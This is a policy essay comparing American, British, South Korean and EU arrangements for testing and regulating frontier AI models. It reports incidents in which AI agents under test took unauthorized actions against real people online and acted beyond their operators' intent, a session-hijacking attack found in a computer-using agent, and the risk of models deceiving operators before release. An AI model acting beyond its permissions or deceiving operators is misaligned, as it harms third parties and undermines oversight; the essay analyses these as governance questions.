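Either bill would have made the center harder to rename. An administration could still have used another name from day to day, just as Trump let the Defense Department call itself the Department of War in September 2025. A legal mission matters more than a legal name, because Congress and the courts can hold the department to it. So far, though, legislators have followed the executive's change of direction. Senator Young's office says the new Senate text reflects the department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center, although both texts now carry names that the center does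 not use.

Neither bill would have protected the director whom the administration dismissed in April. The Senate bill has no rule on who heads the center. The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a director with suitable experience, but the Secretary would judge what is suitable and could dismiss the director at any time. Congress could instead set a fixed term and allow dismissal only for neglect or misconduct. That would be unusual for the head of a small center, since the director of NIST has no such protection, and the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections since 2020. A milder rule would require the Secretary to explain a dismissal to Congress, which would put the reason on the record but would not stop a determined administration.

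A statute can limit how long the director's post stays empty after a resignation such as Fall's. The House bill requires the Secretary to appoint a director within three months of the bill becoming law, so the deadline covers only the first appointment. By early December the center had been without a permanent head for more than four months, which the bill would have allowed.

Both bills would also have allowed public reporting to end. The House bill leaves publication to the director's discretion. Its annual report to two congressional committees would cover new AI capabilities that affect national or economic security, so legislators would at least have received some information in August. But the bill doesn't require the report to include results for particular models, and the public might see none of it. The Senate bill requires the center to publish some tools and guidance, but not its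 evaluations.

Changing "may" to "shall" would not be enough to make publication compulsory, because under the House bill the center would still need a developer's consent to publish what the developer had supplied. The bill leaves unclear whether this covers the results of tests on an unreleased model, which depend on access the developer provides. If it does, companies could block the most important reports. ABC News contrasts AI testing with government crash tests of cars, whose results officials share with the public. A similar rule for AI would have to say that the findings belong to the center, while letting it withhold details that would help an attacker.

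The two bills differ on White House influence. The House bill places the center under the Commerce Secretary, but it lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, and requires the director to consult the head of that office. Reporting to the White House would therefore be partly routine. The Senate bill lets only the center and the company concerned see material that the company marks as confidential. Read literally, this would bar staff from showing a developer's secrets to White House officials, but staff could still share the center's own conclusions in general terms. The clause protects companies more than it protects the center, and it would also keep the material from defense and intelligence agencies that might need it.

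The House bill would have helped most with the center's absence from big decisions. It says the director "shall be included" in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes. That requirement would not have covered the Commerce Department's export directive, which was one department's action, and officials could have argued that Gold Eagle concerned cybersecurity, not AI policy. But the director would have had a legal claim to be included, which the current acting head, who also runs another agency, does not have.

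The House bill would authorize twice the center's current funding. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and, during the committee's session, offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but did not want the question to endanger the bill's progress. Appropriators would not have to provide either amount.

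### The case against codifying, and two other countries

Writing an institute into law can freeze its mandate in a field that changes every few months, but a legislature can avoid most of this by defining the institute's functions broadly and leaving technical definitions to the institute. None of the 17 functions in the Senate bill expressly covers AI agents that act outside their operators' control, the problem behind the incidents of summer 2026. The list is not exhaustive, so the center could still work on such agents, but a director who wanted to avoid the subject could cite the omission. The House bill handles change better because it lets the director decide, and revise, which systems count as frontier systems, and take any other action needed for the center's broad purposes.

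The House bill would speed up hiring for up to 15 experts, although critics can object that a statute slows hiring. The Secretary could hire these experts outside the normal civil service rules, at up to the vice president's salary. The Secretary could also hire any number of other staff in the ordinary way, so the limit of 15 is not directly comparable with AISI's more than 100 technical specialists. However, skilled testers can earn much more at an AI company and may not accept ordinary civil service pay. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too, because he did not yet know the right number.

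A more serious worry is that Congress would codify a weak body and consider the matter settled. A center with $20 million, access to models only with developers' consent and no duty to publish could survive for years without learning much. Supporters can answer that a center established in law is easier to strengthen than one that rests on a departmental decision, and that the study the House bill permits could recommend more powers. The five-year limit would also make Congress return to the subject. But it would let opponents end the center's legal basis by doing nothing, even though the bill is meant to make the center last.

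Britain is the best evidence that a statute is not the main thing an institute needs. AISI has no statute, yet the US center's budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News. The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group, says AISI has ten times the US center's staff and funding in a statement for Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). Even the $20 million in the House bill would be about a quarter of AISI's budget, by the Associated Press's ratio.

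Part of the explanation is constitutional. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can fund an institute it supports. An American president has to persuade Congress, where a program without an authorizing act starts at a disadvantage. The lack of a statute has therefore done AISI little harm while ministers support it. But a government that lost interest could shrink AISI just as easily. That has not happened yet, so it is unclear how well the institute would survive it.

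South Korea, by contrast, has written its institute into law. The government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research institute. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and it took effect in January 2026. Article 12 of the act as passed lists the institute's tasks, which include analyzing risks, researching evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. It also allows the government to fund the institute within the limits of the budget, but sets no amount. The institute cannot demand a model from a company, since the act leaves investigations to the science minister. Under the article, the minister "may" operate such an institute but is not required to, so closing it would not break the law.

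## Should the body that tests models also regulate them?

Since 2024 Britain has debated whether to separate testing from regulation, as South Korea does. A regulator, unlike a tester such as AISI, holds companies to legal rules and can punish those that break them. No British body regulates companies specifically as frontier developers. If Parliament wanted one to, it could give the new powers to AISI or to another body.

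### Labour's promise of 2024

MPs were complaining about access to models before Labour took office. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which the House of Commons science committee found that the new institute could not get access to some developers' models for pre-release testing. The companies had agreed to such tests around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the committee asked the next government to identify any that had refused.

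Labour won the election that July with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. His law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's length body, a public organization that ministers fund and steer but do not run from day to day. Kyle spoke of making the institute independent but did not mention giving it powers to punish, so another authority would presumably have had to enforce the agreements.

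Ministers never introduced the bill. In early 2025 they delayed it while they waited to see what the new Trump administration wanted, and by that summer The Guardian reported that they planned a broader bill, also covering copyright, for a later session of Parliament. When Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. He also gave it a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The new remit had more to do with intelligence and policing than with supervising companies.

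In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), a minister, replied in a written answer titled *AI Security Institute* that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". In October a member of the House of Lords asked about "binding regulatory functions" for AISI. Lloyd (2025), in a reply also titled *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research and repeated the point-of-use policy. Neither minister ruled out new powers or offered any, and their answers gave little reason to expect a bill soon.

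Under the point-of-use policy, each sector's regulator handles AI in that sector. The medicines regulator looks at a diagnostic tool, for example, and the financial regulator looks at a bank's lending software. This suits harms that belong to one industry, but not a developer that is still training or testing a model, because the model isn't yet in use in any industry and no sector regulator has a reason to look at it. According to Narayan, all the incidents of summer 2026 that he described to Parliament arose in testing or development environments.

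### The government's answer to the summer of 2026

Those incidents raised the question again. In a letter dated 4 September, science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Three days later, in his statement to Parliament, Narayan committed the government only to consider whether to strengthen protections against autonomous AI. It could do so through its framework for assessing the cyber defenses of essential services, a forthcoming statutory code of practice, or technical guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI would supply evidence and expertise for that work. In practice, this already separated the two roles, with AISI doing the science and the cyber authorities writing the rules.

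Narayan also told Parliament that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. This is a fair point against panic, but it also weakens the case for leaving safety to the companies. If developers already knew how to prevent the incidents and didn't, better science would not have helped much, but a body with the authority to require known precautions might have.

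Pressure for a regulator grew during September. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

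At Labour's party conference he was less accommodating, and Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes him refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the energy and data centers to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese also quotes, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. The argument also applies only to models built in Britain, and the British public mostly uses models built elsewhere.

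The tone had changed again by 12 October, when Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The Cabinet Office announced the same day that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get companies to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers would also examine how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and promised support for AI verification, the young field of checking companies' claims about how they built and tested a system. The amendment that one commentator reads as letting ministers inspect AI companies and test their systems came a week later, but neither it nor the earlier announcements made AISI a regulator.

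### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry the day after the speech. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees testified first, and the committee put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and then to AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November.

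The report finds that voluntary cooperation guarantees AISI neither access nor disclosure. It also lists ten gaps in British law by subject. The list below groups them by who could fill them, to show how many a testing body could not fill. This grouping is an inference from the committee's headings.

| Who could fill the gap | Gaps in British law |
|---|---|
| Parliament and ministers | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk |
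| A tester | Legal access to models; independent verification of safety claims |
| A regulator | Controls on internal deployment, training and containment; safety evidence before release; compulsory incident reports; power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Courts and tribunals | Liability and redress; protection for whistleblowers |

A law that gave AISI only a right of access would therefore fill one gap fully and help with a second. Half the items on the list need an authority that can order a company to do something or to stop. Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case. Once people have downloaded the weights, AISI cannot get them back, whatever it later finds, so a test result matters only if someone can act on it before the release.

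The committee's wording suggests that it wants a regulator outside AISI. It writes that AISI "is not a regulator", credits AISI's achievements to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants both protected and strengthened. It also wants statutory powers of access, which need not conflict with voluntary cooperation. Many authorities rarely use their compulsory powers because companies prefer cooperating to receiving an order. The main dispute is over whether AI developers would react the same way.

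The report sets out five approaches to regulation: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. It finds each too limited to use alone. Of these, the duty to prevent harm depends most on who enforces it. British workplace safety law has imposed a similar duty since 1974. Employers must keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors judge whether they have done enough. The law can stay the same while machinery changes, but inspectors must understand the machinery to apply it. Many of the people in British government who could make that judgment about frontier AI work at AISI.

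Governments usually reply to a committee's report within two months, which here means January 2027. The closest to an early reply came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before a panel of committee chairs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. Burnham set out four principles: human control of AI, transparency from developers and quick reporting of incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. For verification, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the companies. Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would cooperate, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham answered that he had talked to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments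 to intervene.

The accompanying announcement places no new duty on companies to give outsiders access. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also said that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. Writing standards is a step towards regulating, since a regulator needs a standard to enforce, but companies could ignore these.

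On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that pre-release testing should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to frontier models as a result. That ruled out the step that would give the third principle legal force. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Few supporters of a law would disagree, and his remark doesn't settle whether a law would reduce the risks.

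### Goodwill and the 17 days

Reynolds assumes that voluntary cooperation preserves AISI's access to models, and events that autumn tested this assumption. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models early without antagonising it.

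AISI had no power to punish anybody, yet it lost its early access because the White House asked the companies to suspend it, not because of their attitude to British regulation. A British statute might not have helped either. Faced with a legal duty in Britain and a request from Washington, most of the companies would probably have sided with Washington or delayed their British release. Still, the episode weakens the idea that Britain can secure access by refraining from regulation. Ministers who give up a legal right to test in order to keep the companies' goodwill are relying on voluntary access, which the White House was able to suspend with a request.

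It also gives some support to Reynolds. If the American government can interrupt the arrangement so easily over the order of reviews, it could do so again over a British law it disliked.

### The case for keeping the two jobs apart

The usual argument for separating testing from regulation, also made for voluntary commitments, is that companies are franker with a body that cannot punish them. A developer that gives AISI an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, is helping AISI find faults in its product. If AISI could fine it for those faults, the company's lawyers would want to approve each conversation, and engineers would stop mentioning problems that nobody had asked about. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and some of those discoveries may well have depended on informal help.

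But AISI has never had regulatory powers, so there is no comparison to show what it would have lost by having them. Some developers did not give the institute access in 2024, even though it had no such powers. Keeping testing separate from regulation may make companies that already cooperate more open, but it may not persuade the others to cooperate.

The argument also assumes that companies will treat a tester and a regulator as different bodies when both belong to the same government. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, British officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the government creates a new regulator, even though keeping the regulator separate is meant to protect AISI. Companies would want to know whether AISI passes its findings to the regulator. If it does, telling AISI something is effectively telling the regulator. If it doesn't,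 the regulator may approve a model that scientists elsewhere in government know to be dangerous. The US House bill takes the second approach and would keep what developers share with the center out of regulators' hands.

Giving AISI regulatory powers might also make it harder to recruit staff. It has recruited well even though it pays less than private companies, presumably in part because of the research. People who would take a pay cut to study the newest models might not take one to prepare enforcement cases. This is plausible, but nuclear and medicines regulators employ good scientists, and a body with real power over frontier AI would attract some people whom a research institute does not.

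Separation can also protect the findings. An authority that has approved a model has a reason not to discover later that the model is dangerous. AISI's letter to Burnham in November shows what a tester without that incentive can write. As Burnham read it out, the institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. A regulator responsible for keeping AI under control would have been reporting its own likely failure. But a tester with no enforcement role can still depend on companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to soften its reports, because a harsh one could lose it access to the next model.

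The pool of people with the right expertise is also small. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a government research agency, after taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, which she called a clear conflict of interest. ARIA neither tests nor regulates models, but a body that did either would recruit from the same pool and would need rules for such cases.

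AISI's own conduct provides another argument for separating testing from regulation, though supporters of separation seldom use it. In one of that summer's incidents, an agent that AISI was testing and had deliberately given internet access acted beyond what its operators intended. According to Narayan, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated itself, published the results and tightened its security. That was a responsible reaction, but an institute that runs dangerous models is also a source of risk. If it were the regulator too, it would be enforcing containment rules against companies while judging its own breaches of them.

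### The case for one body

A regulator without testers must rely on the company's own measurements, which is also the weakness of a bare duty to publish. It could ask AISI to check them, but it would receive the findings as a summary and would have to ask AISI again when the company's engineers disputed it. The two bodies would also compete for the same few specialists. Byrne's committee warns that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling the right skills, and dividing them between two employers would make that harder.

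Narayan (2026) has himself made a version of this case, perhaps without meaning to. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he recalls that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills and factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833, Parliament created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. He concludes that passing laws is not enough and that a government needs institutions with "deep expertise to act".

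His example, the first factory inspectors, did both jobs. They could enter mills, make rules and even sit as magistrates over the owners they inspected. In 1844 Parliament took away their powers to make rules and to judge, but they went on inspecting and prosecuting. Their successors at the Health and Safety Executive still do, and the same organization has a scientific laboratory. AISI has similar expertise but none of these powers. Factory law failed without inspectors, but that is no reason to expect a body like AISI to do better without legal powers.

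Few people now would let an inspector judge a case as well as bring it, and a combined AI authority could be limited in the same way. It could have its own scientists and enforcement staff, but companies could appeal its decisions to an independent tribunal. This would protect them from arbitrary decisions. It would do less to encourage candor, since the people a developer confided in would still work for the body that might prosecute it.

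### What aviation can and cannot show

Aviation has kept investigators and regulators apart for decades. In Britain the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. In the United States the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates. The American board began as part of the Transportation Department, but Congress made it fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticize the department and its agencies. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The rules also restrict the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, which gives pilots and engineers some protection when they talk to investigators.

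Air accident investigators cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. They publish recommendations, and in the United States the Transportation Department must answer those of the National Transportation Safety Board in writing within 90 days, though it may refuse them. The investigators' conclusions therefore reach both the regulator and the public, while much of the raw testimony stays protected.

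The law lets air accident investigators enter premises, take wreckage and demand documents without consent. AISI has neither a power to punish nor a right to inspect, and people in the British debate often defend the absence of both with the argument about candor. That argument applies much more strongly to the power to punish than to the right to inspect. Experience in aviation suggests that people will talk fairly openly to an investigator who can compel evidence, as long as the investigator cannot use it against them.

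The comparison fails because accident investigators start work after a crash, whereas AISI does its most valuable work before a model's release. The nearest equivalent in aviation is certification, in which the regulator examines a new aircraft design before it may carry passengers. Aviation therefore supports separating accident investigation from regulation, but it also supports having the regulator examine new products itself, and AISI's main work looks more like examining new products.

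Aircraft certification also shows the risk of a regulator having too little expertise of its own. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and Boeing did not fully disclose how new flight-control software worked. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had the legal power it needed but lacked an independent understanding of the software. A British AI regulator would have the same problem if AISI's scientists stayed outside it and shared little with it.

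Two other differences make AI harder to regulate than aircraft. A plane crash is public and leaves wreckage, while an AI incident inside a company may leave only computer logs that the company controls. Aircraft engineers also have agreed standards for when a wing is strong enough, but nobody has an equivalent for when a model is safe to release, so an AI regulator would have to develop its standards while enforcing them. That is a reason to keep scientists closely involved in the decision, and perhaps also to wait before making their results legally binding.

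### The European Union's combined office

The European Union gave both jobs to one body, the AI Office, which the European Commission set up within its own staff in 2024. The office has people working on safety and people working on compliance. The Commission can evaluate models through the office, and it can also order changes and impose fines. An official who doubts a company's report can in principle have a colleague test the claim, without negotiating access or asking another agency for help.

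The AI Act partly separates testing from enforcement. It lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and a panel of outside scientists can warn the AI Office about a model's risks. These outsiders do not answer for enforcement decisions, and they help an office that has to compete with AI companies for staff. The arrangement's weak point is political, because the Commission both enforces the act and negotiates trade with the United States, whose government dislikes European rules for American technology companies. A finding against a large American developer would be awkward for the Commission.

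It is too early to say whether companies tell the AI Office less than they tell AISI, because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models date only from August 2026. The argument from candor will look much weaker if the developers that work with AISI before release also give the AI Office early and useful access, and stronger if they respond through lawyers and provide only the legal minimum. However, AISI cannot require even that minimum from an unwilling company.

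Britain does not have to copy either arrangement in full. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to examine models but no power to punish, and give a separate regulator the power to order changes. It could also require that regulator to respond publicly to AISI's findings within a fixed time, as American transport officials must respond to crash investigators. This would let AISI's scientists keep doing science and stop the regulator from quietly ignoring them. It would not satisfy Reynolds, who objects to any legal duty to test, whoever enforces it.

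The government's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may lead to AISI both testing and regulating models without Parliament having debated whether it should. If the clause does let ministers test AI companies' systems, they will need people who know how, and AISI is the obvious place to find them. The same scientists could then be testing one model with its developer's consent and another on a minister's order.

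## Testing models before release: by agreement or by legal power

Voluntary and legally required tests could use the same scientists and exercises, but they differ in who decides whether a test happens, when it starts and how much of the model the testers see. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer makes the final decision on each of these. A law can settle them in advance, as long as its drafters know what a useful test requires.

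### How a voluntary test works

A voluntary test starts with a signed agreement. The US center reached its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and TokenFeed reports that it has since added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 agreements covered major new models in general, so the two sides did not have to negotiate a new agreement for each one. But the developer still chooses whether and when to hand over a particular model.

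The developer then gives the institute access, which can be ordinary or deep. With ordinary access, testers type requests and read the answers, much as a customer would. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they learn that a safeguard worked, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it. To find that out, they need deeper access, such as a copy of the model without its safeguards, an explanation of how the safeguards work, or the results of the developer's own tests. The AI Security Institute has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it "non-public tooling and safeguard details". According to TokenFeed, the US center has also received some models with their safeguards partly removed.

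Outside testers have had anywhere from zero to more than 20 working days to test a model before its release. In less than a week they can run the exercises they already have, but they need longer to design new ones for whatever is unusual about the model.

Many of the tests measure how often something happens in repeated runs. In July 2026 AISI ran one cyber exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Nine of those 10 runs seem to have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it accepted that its setup had partly enabled the behavior. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary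 customer would see such behavior, but better evidence of what a model may attempt without those filters.

The institute reports to its own government and discusses its findings with the developer. The public sees what the institute decides to publish and what the developer puts in its system card. AISI published a first report on the July exercise on 4 August, and in October it and Anthropic each published a further analysis. AISI can publish quickly. In April 2026 it was the only government organization outside the United States with access to Anthropic's first Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

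A bad result does not oblige the developer to do anything. The company can fix the problem, hold the model back or release it unchanged, though it often has good reason to fix the problem. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day. The repair served both the company and the public, since customers don't want a product that strangers can take over, but their interests may differ when the only remedy is to delay a profitable model.

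### Voluntary access in the United States

President Trump added a second route in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, mainly to judge what the models could do in a cyberattack. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The National Security Agency maintains a classified benchmark for deciding which models qualify. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers can refuse to give early access but cannot opt out of this benchmarking. The order also rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

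In practice the administration has had other ways to get what it wants from developers. To end June's export restrictions on its models, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and were deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve releases.

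The American system is voluntary in law but less so in practice, because a developer takes a considerable risk if it refuses a government that can block its exports. In August, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and four colleagues complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). This matters for the case against legislation because, without a statute, officials can still press companies, but there are no published criteria and no obvious way for a company to appeal.

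### Models that missed the test

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company declined to submit the model, although it had given access to similar American organizations. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The company did not publicly explain its decision. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

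Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects these releases with the White House's request that American agencies review new models before AISI did. Officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That aim is reasonable if a model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, but British hospitals and ministries run the same software and also need time to prepare.

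A senior US official told Politico that this had been American policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy might also explain the missing test of Mythos 5.1, and the American review of GPT-6 Astra must have finished early enough for AISI to test the model afterwards. Neither company confirmed this. In any case, a developer that had cooperated with AISI for years stopped doing so for at least one model, and AISI had no legal way to object.

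Whether a late test is still useful depends on how the developer releases the model. The US center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it found the two security flaws only in the released product. OpenAI could still repair them because the software ran on its own servers. The center could use its assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model with downloadable weights, to warn users, but it could not change the copies they already had. The law could sensibly set a firm testing deadline before a developer publishes weights and allow more flexibility for a model that the developer can withdraw or correct.

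### Models that developers use before releasing them

Even a perfect pre-release test comes late if the developer has been using the model for months. Its staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help train a successor, with access to the company's most sensitive systems. A model that deceives its operators could do harm there before it has any outside customers, and thieves could steal it. Narayan's account of the summer's incidents, all of which arose in testing or development environments, suggests that much of the danger already arises before release.

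A test tied to release misses the period before release, because the developer decides when to release the model. A company that never releases its best model might never have to submit it for testing. It could also use that model internally and submit a weaker version for release, and the authority would have no reason to know that the stronger one existed.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that oversight begin before a model is trained. Developers would first have to notify the government before a very large training run, and later also submit a risk assessment. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators do with rocket launches and some biological experiments. This would stop a company from training such a model in secret. It would not replace testing, which requires a trained model. Belfield uses the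 amount of computing power as a stand-in for danger because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

A legislature could also start the testing period when a developer's staff, or its AI agents, first use a model for real work. This is closer to when the danger arises than either training or release. The rule would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would need the company's internal records, and developers try out many versions that never become products. It would have to exempt brief experiments without letting a company claim that exemption for all internal use.

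### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union governs access to the most capable models by law. Its AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks, and adds duties for those that pose a systemic risk, one large enough to affect the whole European market. Three articles set out what the Commission can do if it doubts a developer.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline.

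Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents leave compliance in doubt, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an API (the connection business customers use) or by other technical means, including the source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act's term for these is "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

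The AI Office may talk to the developer before using any of these powers, and the Commission can make a promise from those talks binding. This leaves room for cooperation, though the developer negotiates knowing that the Commission can compel it.

These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' own duties began. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which would mainly postpone rules for high-risk uses of AI. It would also have the AI Office supervise systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The package was not meant to weaken the three articles.

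In early December 2026 the powers were four months old, and there was no well-documented case of the European Commission using them to compel a developer to give it access to a model. The Commission may have asked for documents without announcing it. The European example shows that a legislature can write such powers, but it is too early to say how well they work.

These powers also do not amount to a pre-release test, because the AI Act does not require developers to wait while officials examine a model. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. Officials could therefore recall a dangerous product under Article 93 but might struggle to examine a more dangerous model that the same company kept to itself.

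### Warner's two bills

In July 2026, Warner proposed a stricter rule about timing in the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), they would hand over the weights, configuration files and the software needed to run the model. A company that failed to give access would get a warning and seven days to comply, then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

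The July bill would have compelled developers to submit models for testing, but they could have released them without acting on the results or following the NSA's guidance. King & Spalding also note that the bill does not require developers to wait for the tests to finish before release, or provide a way to settle disagreements about the results. A developer could therefore release a model before a slow or understaffed tester had finished.

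On 29 September Warner made a different proposal. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to write binding technical and security standards for developers. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans and report serious incidents promptly. The binding standards address the main weakness of the July bill, which would have let developers treat all the government's conclusions as advice.

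Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. This stopped the bill without a vote, so the episode doesn't show how many senators would have supported it. Warner promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

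The sponsors' arguments were mostly about companies' incentives. Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether companies heading for record stock market listings would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits. Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed to the safety incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed. Warner said he had cut the bill down as far as he could and had met no senator of either party who thought Congress should do nothing.

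Cruz thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, described AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating hastily. His concern about authority has some force, because the same department had issued June's export directive and its testing center had lost two directors within a few months. Warner had called the administration's oversight opaque in August, and his bill would have given that administration a new board. Judges could review the board's decisions, but the government would still need people to run the tests.

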